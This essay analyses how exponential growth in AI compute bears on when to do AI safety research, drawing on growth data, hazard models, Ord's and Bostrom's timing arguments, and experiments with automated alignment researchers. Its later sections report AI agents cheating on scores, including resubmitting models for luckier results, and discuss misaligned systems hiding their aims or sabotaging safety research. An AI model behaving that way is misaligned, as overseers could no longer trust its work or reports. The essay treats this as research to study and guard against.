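# Exponential growth in AI compute and the timing of safety work

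## How exponential growth puts most of the total at the end

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Money at a fixed interest rate grows this way, as does a colony of bacteria with plenty of food. The computing work behind artificial intelligence has followed this pattern since about 2010. People in the field call both this work and the chips that do it "compute". *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates that compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Developers use compute to train models, which gain their abilities from data during training, and to run the finished models for users.

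When a quantity doubles at a steady pace, about half of its cumulative total comes from the latest doubling period. This affects any plan for when to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers, money and political attention are scarce, and people disagree about when to use them. Some would hold back most of the work until the dangerous systems are close enough to study. Others would start the slow parts early, and still others would respond to harms as they appear or slow AI development itself near the end.

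### The arithmetic of doublings

Suppose the world's use of AI compute doubles every period, so that the length of a period is the doubling time. If the world uses 1 unit in the first period, it uses 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the next four. The 16 units of the fifth period exceed the 15 units of the first four combined, so they make up more than half of the cumulative total, which is everything used since the start. The latest period exceeds all earlier ones combined however long the sequence runs. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that each doubling brings as much growth as all previous history. They cite the physicist Albert Bartlett, who thought people chronically fail to grasp this.

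For growth that is smooth and not in jumps, let use run at the rate u(t) = u₀ · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Adding up all use from the distant past to a date T gives

U(T) = u(T) · d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 · d · u(T).

The cumulative total is therefore a fixed multiple of the current rate, and it doubles just as fast. Go back k doublings from today and the total was 2^k times smaller. Everything since then makes up the rest:

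share of the total in the last k doublings = 1 − 2^(−k).

One doubling holds 50%, two hold 75%, three hold 87.5%, and ten hold 99.9%.

If AI compute use doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times (24/7) in two years. Use before the last two years therefore makes up about 2^(−3.4), or 9%, of the cumulative total, and the last two years account for the other 91%. These shares are about the same whether the earlier growth lasted five years or fifty years.

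Ten years of growth from a definite start, with a doubling every six months, makes twenty doublings. In the same units as before, the first ten doublings add up to 1,023 units and all twenty to 1,048,575. The first five years therefore account for about 0.1% of the total, and the last year accounts for 75%.

The formula is easier to apply to published growth rates when written in years. If a quantity grows g-fold a year, the latest twelve months contain 1 − 1/g of the cumulative total: 60% at 2.5-fold growth, 80% at fivefold, and 90% at tenfold.

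### How fast compute and use are growing

The steepest well-documented trend on the supply side is in the compute used for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months. If developers launch about the same number of these runs each year, the latest year accounts for four-fifths of all the compute ever used in them.

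It is hard to tell whether this trend has begun to slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models, whose developers keep the details private, are thin after early 2025, so the fivefold figure rests mostly on older models. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown, though. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth came from longer training runs, and developers are unlikely to let a run go on for much more than a year.

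The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers held 20% of the stock and kept growing that much faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth at that point.

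Installed compute, the combined capacity of the AI chips in existence, grows more slowly. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. The world had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which matches the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026. Installed compute tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the capacity in existence at the end of the year had been added that year.

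New capacity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds the signs of a further slowdown since 2024 statistically insignificant, and they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Installed compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, while additions to it have been growing 2.5-fold. Installed compute is the sum of past additions, minus whatever owners have retired. The surge of 2023 made additions very large compared with the stock, so the stock could grow faster than additions for some years, but this effect is temporary. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in installed compute will gradually slow to the same rate, and its doubling time will lengthen from seven months to nine, even without any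 new trouble in the chip industry. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, which is consistent with this slowdown.

The best available measure of use is the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Growth thus fell from roughly 49-fold in the first year to 7-fold in the second. Traffic from outside developers who build on Google's models shows no such slowing. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion over the next four quarters. This traffic grew by around 40% to 60% every quarter, which is close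 to exponential growth.

China's government publishes a national count of AI token use. In early 2024 the country used 100 billion tokens a day. Eighteen months later, at the end of June 2025, daily use had passed 30 trillion, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports a daily rate of 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and a total of 21.1 quadrillion for the year. Because daily use was still climbing toward 30 trillion in the first half of 2025, those six months can hold at most about a quarter of the year's tokens.

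If daily use had risen a hundredfold at a steady exponential rate over the year, the first half would have accounted for just 9% of a total of about 8 quadrillion tokens. The official total is well over twice that, which means that growth came in a burst and then eased. Real growth is less even than the formula assumes, and in this case less of the total came late in the year. Growth then surged again, with daily use reaching 140 trillion tokens in March 2026 and passing 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). At the June rate, China uses as many tokens every six weeks as it did in all of 2025.

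No official count covers the whole world. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, growing about tenfold a year. China's June rate alone works out at 45 quadrillion a quarter, so either growth that spring was extraordinary or the two counts do not cover the same activity. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* raises a more basic problem, which is that a token count mostly reflects computing effort and can rise much faster than the number of things people get done. For example, an AI agent that rereads a long file at every step processes many tokens to complete one task.

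| What grows | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Unclear; likely ahead |
| Installed compute | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Probably; 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| New capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Yes, from 6-fold in 2023 |
| Tokens, all Google products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 7-fold | 4.4 months | Yes, from 49-fold |
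| Tokens, outside developers using Google's models | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | No |
| Tokens, China | June 2025 to June 2026 | about 17-fold | 3 months | Yes, but in bursts |
| Tokens, worldwide (rough estimate) | as of May 2026 | about 10-fold | 3.6 months | Unknown |

Token use cannot grow faster than computing capacity indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, against roughly tenfold growth in demand. Smaller models and better software have filled the gap so far, and they may continue to for a while. Over the latest year, capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. But that is still well below tenfold, so unless efficiency improves much faster, growth in token use has to slow toward growth in capacity. For the next several years, a doubling time of seven to nine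 months is a safer assumption than the three or four months in recent token counts.

### Why the curve cannot show that the end is near

These shares are all measured back from a chosen date, which can be any date. On a steady exponential, half of all the compute used by the end of 2015 was used in the doubling period that ended then. The same was true in 2020 and is true now. Moving the date forward by a time s multiplies both the total and the amount used in each preceding period by 2^(s/d), where d is the doubling time, so the shares don't change.

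Someone who notices that most of the AI use in history took place in the past year can infer the growth rate, but not how many doublings remain. The last few doublings before growth stops or a decisive outcome occurs look like all the others while they are under way, so people can identify them with certainty only afterward. Evidence that the end is close has to come from other sources, such as limits on electricity and money, or forecasts of when AI will reach some critical ability.

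The share of the eventual total reached so far depends heavily on how far away the decisive outcome is. With a seven-month doubling time, everything so far amounts to 9% of the eventual total if the outcome is two years away, and about 0.3% if it is five years away.

The claim that most of the total falls at the end also assumes that the period being counted ends when growth does, or soon after. If growth stops because chip makers run out of capital, and nothing else changes, annual use stays flat at the level it had reached. The total up to that point is 1.44 · d · u, where d is the doubling time and u is the rate of use when growth stops. Flat use adds u for every unit of time, so later use exceeds all earlier use after 1.44 doubling times. That is ten months for a doubling time of seven months, and thirteen for one of nine. With the seven-month doubling time, about 96% of all AI use would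 have come after growth stopped by the time the plateau had lasted twenty years.

A slowdown in growth has the same effect. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14, the next doubling passes through the same levels of use but takes twice as long. It therefore adds twice the previous total, whereas at the old pace it would have added an amount equal to that total. The final doublings make up most of the total only if some event ends the period being counted, such as a catastrophe or a lasting solution to the safety problem.

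### Compute and its logarithm

Use adds up unit by unit, but capability, meaning what the best systems can do, seems to rise by roughly the same amount with each doubling of compute. Capability would then follow the logarithm of compute, so if compute grows exponentially, capability would rise in a straight line over time.

In the ten-year example with six-month doublings, capability rises twenty steps, one per doubling. Ten come in the first five years, using 0.1% of the total compute, and the other ten come in the last five, using the remaining 99.9%. Progress is steady over the decade, even though nearly all the compute is used in the second half.

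The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a single score, has risen in roughly a straight line. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or about 2.3 doublings, so the recent pace is about six points per doubling. That overstates the effect of training compute alone, because better algorithms and longer reasoning at the time of use also contributed. The jump from 6 points to 14 also shows that a new method can change the slope.

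O'Neill and colleagues instead measure ability by the difficulty of the tasks that models complete with 80% success. On that scale, ability doubles every seven months, more than tripling each year and growing a thousandfold in about six years. The same systems can improve linearly in index points and exponentially in task difficulty, much as a steady climb in decibels is an exponential rise in sound power. Capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit, so whether most progress comes at the end depends on the scale chosen.

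For safety, the relevant scale is the one that tracks danger, and we can't determine which scale that is from the growth of compute. O'Neill and colleagues leave open whether the seven-month trend holds for real-world tasks. Economic effects may grow more slowly still, since firms take time to adopt what the models can already do.

### State, step and use hazard

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Danger from AI could build up in at least three ways, and each relates differently to the exponential curve.

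State hazard accumulates for as long as a system of a given capability exists. For example, if a company keeps a model on its servers that can help design a pathogen, there is a small chance each month that thieves copy it. Storing the model for two years carries twice the hazard of storing it for one, regardless of how much people use it.

Step hazard accrues with each advance to a more capable system, however fast the advance. Suppose each new generation of models has a 1% chance of having harmful goals that its developers' tests miss, and that these goals lead to disaster soon after release. Five generations then carry the same hazard whether they take two years or ten.

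Each use of AI adds to use hazard, so the hazard grows with compute. If every agent task has the same tiny chance of setting off a disaster, ten times as many tasks carry ten times the hazard.

Apply all three to the ten years of six-month doublings, with the danger per month, per step and per unit of use held constant and one step of capability to each doubling:

| Kind of hazard | Share in the first five years | Share in the last year |
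|---|---|---|
| State | 50% | 10% |
| Step | 50% | 10% |
| Use | 0.1% | 75% |

Only use hazard is back-loaded simply because compute is. The other hazards are back-loaded only under a further assumption. If monthly state hazard starts at zero and rises linearly with capability, 25% of it falls in the first five years and 19% in the last year. If it rises in proportion to compute, it behaves exactly like use hazard. Safety work counteracts back-loading by lowering the danger per month, per step or per use over time. The claim that nearly all the danger lies in the final doublings therefore depends on how danger scales, which cannot be established from the growth figures.

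Turning hazard into a probability takes one more rule. Add up the hazard over a period and call the sum H. Cut the period into many short intervals, each with a tiny chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each, and as the intervals shrink this product approaches e^(−H). The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

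P = 1 − e^(−H).

When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to it, so an H of 0.1 gives 9.5%. As H grows, the probability falls further below it, because H has no upper limit but a probability cannot exceed 100%. An H of 0.7 gives about 50%, an H of 1 gives 63%, and an H of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose all AI use so far has carried a cumulative use hazard of 0.05, small enough that the absence of a catastrophe is unsurprising. If the danger per unit of use stays constant, the next doubling of cumulative use adds another 0.05, or about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The next three doublings together add 0.35, or about 30%, and the next five add 1.55, or about 79%. With a doubling time of seven months, five doublings take just under three years.

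Even here, the last doubling adds less to the chance of catastrophe than you would expect from its share of the hazard. It accounts for 0.8 of the total hazard of 1.55, slightly more than half, but the world reaches it only if there is no catastrophe in the first four doublings, and the chance of that is 47%. The overall chance of catastrophe is 79%, with 53 percentage points from the first four doublings and 26 from the last.

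## The case for doing most safety research late

Delaying safety research makes sense only if an hour of it will achieve more during the final doublings of AI compute than it does today. Even if most of the danger lies in those doublings, the work to prevent it could be done earlier. Those who favor late work argue that later researchers will achieve more per hour because they will understand the problem better, have the dangerous systems available to study, and be able to hand much of the labor to AI.

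### Nearsightedness

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the basic argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the greatest of these risks and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that a different risk was more serious, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She couldn't have known this when she began, but she exposed herself to such bad luck by starting so early.

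The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to counter it, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Later researchers also inherit better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Nearsightedness mainly affects direct safety research, the work on the technical problem itself. It does much less harm to capacity building, which enlarges or improves later effort, because money, influence and skilled people stay useful whatever the threat turns out to be. Capacity building also gains from an early start. The sooner a movement corrects a wrong direction, which Ord calls course setting, the less it loses. Education and better organization, his examples of self-improvement, bring benefits for longer if they start early. Ord also suggests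 that an hour spent attracting people to the cause could well yield a hundred hours of later work, until most of those who are easy to reach have joined. Money in a bank or the stock market grows more slowly, and might buy twice as much labor after two or three decades.

Ord thought early capacity building could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If both of his guesses are relative to late research, an hour of early capacity building is worth a hundred hours of early direct research. He had no data behind these figures, but the difference is so large that capacity building would still be worth more even if they were well off. His only reason to start direct research early was serial depth, the number of research steps that people must take one after another, and he was less certain of it than of anything else on his list.

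Ord recommended putting more effort into capacity building over the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. He thought some direct research should start at once, but for its side effects: finding out whether a risk was real, winning academic respect, or keeping donors and supporters interested.

This advice depended on dangerous AI being far off. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers said 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If it comes in the late 2020s instead, a decade of capacity building used up most of the available time. Uncertainty about timing is central to Owen Cotton-Barratt's reply to Ord. By the same reasoning, someone who now expects dangerous systems within a few years has much less nearsightedness to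 overcome, and should be moving from capacity building to direct research.

### Having the real system to study

Ord worried that early researchers would pick the wrong problem. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that until recently they had hardly anything to study. He thinks that calls in 2023 to pause AI development made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems (ways an AI system's aims can differ from what its developers intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

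He thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two with such models, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk, and he now wants developers to slow down to gain that time.

A pause in 2023 would have held back Amodei's own company, but so would the slowdown he proposes today, so the argument is hard to dismiss as self-serving. It applies only to experiments on AI models, and is no reason to put off training researchers, writing laws or working on theory.

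The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait before developers launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Before the launch, everyone faces the ordinary risk of death, which he sets at 1 in 40 a year. After a successful launch, better medicine cuts it to 1 in 1,400. A failed launch kills everyone. Safety work lowers the chance of failure by a fraction g each year, so that after t years it is

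p(t) = p₀ · (1 − g)^t,

where p₀ is the chance of failure if the launch took place today. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model, the best moment to launch comes when

p(t) · (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁,

with m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and r = −ln(1 − g). Suppose the initial risk is 20%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best launch date is 2.6 years away, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. If it lowers the risk by only 10% a year, the best date is eight months away, with a risk of 18.6%. Slow safety progress thus leads to an earlier and far more dangerous launch, because waiting buys so little.

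In a fuller version, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Phase 1 lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bostrom doesn't try to distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, when researchers can probe the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. The gains then shrink as they run out of easy problems.

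| Phase | What researchers work on | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaker precursors and theory | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | The real system, for the first time | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | The real system, after the easiest fixes | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | Harder problems in the real system | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Fundamental research, new designs | No limit | 2% |

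On these assumptions, the 3.6 months of phase 2a lower the risk by 30%, while five years of phase 1 at the slower rate lower it by only 23%. A month of work with the real system lowers the risk as much as almost two years without it at the slower rate, or nearly one year at the faster rate. This discounts early work even more than Ord's factor of ten does, though Bostrom measures calendar time and Ord measured labor.

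The best pause is usually short. If AGI is five years away and phase 1 runs at the slower rate, the best pause lasts 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, about nine months for 20%, and 1.3 years for 50%. It reaches five years only at initial risks of 95% or more. If AGI is ten years away, it never exceeds 1.3 years. Bostrom, who sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also considers someone who could shorten phase 1. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20% or 50%, that person's best plan is to skip phase 1 entirely and pause for 1.3 years once the system exists.

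Testing makes the pause more flexible, allowing an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. In one variant, nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. In the five-year scenario, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%.

Most of these results depend on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes, giving reasons for it but no measurements. He also keeps the rate in phase 2a at 70% even when phase 1 disappears. Researchers without years of practice on weaker systems, or the tools that those years produce, would probably make slower progress with the real one. So the model can't show that early work is worth little, since it assumes that late progress doesn't depend on early work.

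The windfall also depends on someone pausing. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If it paused alone, it could get through phase 2a but not much further before a competitor caught up. A longer pause needs agreement or compulsion, and he lists fourteen ways this could backfire. For example, pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more.

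Researchers may draw the wrong conclusions from studying the real system, too. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims, or even how intelligent it is.

Häggström objects mainly to the values in the model, which leaves out future generations and counts people's well-being but largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of humanity before taking such a risk. His alarm is understandable, since with AGI five years away and an initial risk of 50%, the best launch date in the model leaves a 20% chance that everyone dies.

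Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and its implications are worth knowing. Those implications depend heavily on what people value. One reader rebuilt the simplest version and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the recommended wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Changing the values in this way affects how long people should wait, but not when research is most productive, which depends on whether the windfall is real.

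### Labor that grows with compute

Few people work on AI safety, and they work at human speed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that if the problem takes a great deal of labor, people may need that labor fast, and humans alone may be unable to supply it.

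AI could make up the shortfall in safety research. If the amount of safety research that AI does grows in proportion to compute, half of it will happen during the last doubling of compute, and seven-eighths during the last three. With a doubling time of nine months, three doublings take just over two years. On this view, today's researchers are contributing a small part of the total, and AI will soon do the rest.

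When human work is counted too, the share of safety research done in the last doubling period takes a while to approach half. Suppose human researchers do one unit of work in every doubling period and have already done ten. AI then does one unit in the next period and doubles its output in each period after that.

| Periods, counting the one in which AI matches humans | All safety research so far | Done in the latest period | Share |
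|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 5 | 46 | 17 | 37% |
| 7 | 144 | 65 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,043 | 513 | 49% |

Seven doublings at nine months each take a little over five years. Better software would shorten this. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, seven doublings would take just over three years. If the decisive systems arrive before the seven doublings are complete, human work makes up a larger part of the total than the simple argument implies.

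Labor is also not the same as progress. Suppose progress per month grows with labor raised to some power λ. The last doubling of labor then brings

1 − 2^(−λ)

of all the progress. If twice the labor always brings twice the progress, λ is 1 and the share is 50%. If λ is 0.5, the share is 29%, and if λ is 0.2, it is 13%. Research with great serial depth has a low λ, because a thousand extra workers can't begin the fifth step until someone has finished the fourth.

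Someone also has to check the work. Suppose a person needs an hour to check twenty hours of AI research, and developers use only what people have checked. Even if every human researcher did nothing else, usable AI labor could not grow beyond twenty times the human workforce. AI would reach that limit a little more than four doublings after matching human researchers, and more compute would then add only unchecked results. AI could help raise the limit, though people would have to trust the AI that builds the checks. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI output as one of the main uses for automated researchers.

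That trust could fail if an AI system with aims of its own sabotaged the research on purpose, which people in the field call scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest mistakes could also be enough to make it fail. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which developers use AI agents to build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents, and hand over more of the research each time. They argue that even if no agent is scheming, the result could be "catastrophically misleading safety cases" that persuade researchers to trust a badly misaligned system.

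### How well AI does safety research today

Two experiments from 2026 show that AI can already do some of this work very well. In the earlier one, by Wen and colleagues, agents running on Anthropic's Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. People will face a larger version of this problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of combined research time and about $18,000.

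In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents the wider task of reducing ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then shared its result with the others and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

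The researchers made cheating difficult. Agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every one to score above zero. The researchers also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behavior and the human researchers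 closed 20%. Runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without being able to test them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But cheap repetition is the advantage claimed in the labor argument. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150.

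Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to what developers would need in the final doublings, when each model may have to help align a stronger successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full production training. Both scores cover only the same ten failures, so they don't measure alignment in general.

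The success depended on quick experiments. Five agents can get through 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If each run took a week, they would need 30 weeks, and adding agents would help only with attempts that don't build on earlier results. Slow experiments could become a serious problem because the worst failures may show up only when AI agents work on their own for days. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment research may then advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

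The agents also built on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods drew on a technique published in 2023. Against jailbreaks, they used a 2024 discovery about how models represent refusal internally. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in a sycophancy test, the best method closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although they ran each condition only once. This is evidence against Amodei's claim that there was little to learn from the models of 2023. But sycophancy is a fault of chatbots, and his point was mostly about agents that deceive and cheat.

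Above all, the agents had benchmarks to aim at. When nobody has noticed a failure or found a way to measure it, someone has to decide what is worth studying, and AI is much worse at deciding that. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance.

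Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because someone flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, but none of the other four models in that comparison improved consistently.

The human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable either. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and a commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Some of the models' errors also look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and when Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs affected. But for now, people still have to choose the direction of safety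 research.

They have to check the results too, which is hard even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled proposals for code changes, and researchers who read them often formed false impressions. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when. In the larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about an AI system that was trying hard to hide its cheating.

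AI is doing more of the research at the leading companies. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors. He says this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. His account fits the prediction that AI labor will arrive quickly, but the labor he describes is making AI more capable.

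If companies keep dividing AI labor between safety and capabilities as they do now, a doubling of safety research will come with a doubling of the capabilities research that brings the danger closer. The AI labor available later will give safety an advantage only if developers shift it toward safety just when using it to improve their models would be most profitable.

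## The case for doing safety research early

If research hours are interchangeable, an hour of safety work in 2016 and an hour in 2026 add the same amount to what people know when dangerous systems arrive. Starting early then has no advantage, and cheap AI labor could make the early work look trivial. In the earlier example, human researchers had done ten units of work before AI matched them. By its tenth nine-month period, AI would do another ten units in about five days.

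People who favor an early start reply that the value of an hour of research depends on when it is done. Early work can bring in more researchers, change the direction of later research, or begin a series of steps that must be done in order. AI may also arrive so soon that early work is the only safety work that gets done.

### Growth and direction

A researcher who trains others contributes more than their own hours. If the field grows by a fifth each year because its members recruit and teach, one extra member today means about six extra members in ten years. This effect depends on existing members causing the growth. If students join because ChatGPT made AI famous, an early recruit adds only one person. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or collapse.

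Choosing a better research direction is worth more when more research follows. Suppose a month of careful thought makes all later research 1% more useful. The gain is 0.1 units if 10 units of research remain, and 10 units if 1,000 remain. Abundant AI labor therefore raises the value of early hours spent choosing what to study, even though it lowers the value of ordinary early hours. AI models are also still poor at making this choice. Nearsightedness limits this benefit too, since people who choose a direction early may choose badly.

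### Serial depth

Ord compares research with great serial depth to a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one story before they can start on the next. Extra workers cannot push the total time below what these steps take. A simple formula for the length of a research program is

T = S + P/w,

where S is the time the serial steps take with unlimited staff, P is the work that people can divide among themselves, in person-years, and w is the number of workers.

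A safety research program might have six years of work that must be done in sequence, plus 600 person-years that can be divided among researchers. A hundred people would need twelve years to finish it, a thousand would need 6.6, and a million would need just over six. If dangerous systems are five years away, no workforce can finish in time, and the program should have started at least a year ago.

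Starting early on the longest chain of steps in a safety research program lets the program finish sooner. How much this helps depends on when decisive AI arrives. If there is a 10% chance that it arrives in a particular year, finishing just before that year instead of just after it raises the chance of being ready by 10 percentage points. An earlier start adds almost nothing if the program would finish well before or long after every plausible arrival date.

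AI could also shorten the serial steps, because it can think faster than people. If four of the six serial years are spent thinking and two waiting for experiments, AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.4 years. The case for an early start is therefore strongest for work that faster thinking doesn't speed up much, such as long training runs or tests of how AI agents behave over months.

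The examples Ord knew from business suggested that serial depth justifies a head start of a couple of years at most. His later history of nuclear weapons, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), offers better but mixed evidence. Ord recounts that Enrico Fermi's team split uranium atoms in 1934 without realizing it, and that the world's physicists and chemists took four more years to work out what was happening.

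The American bomb program spent about three years under a badly run committee, with only $15 million. Once the government committed itself, the program spent $1.8 billion in three years and built two kinds of bomb, saving time by trying several methods at once. Money thus compressed the engineering into three years, but the world's scientists had needed four years to recognize fission, though it seemed obvious in hindsight. If AI safety still lacks an idea of that kind, a large, late increase in research labor might not produce it in time.

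### When the deadline may come early

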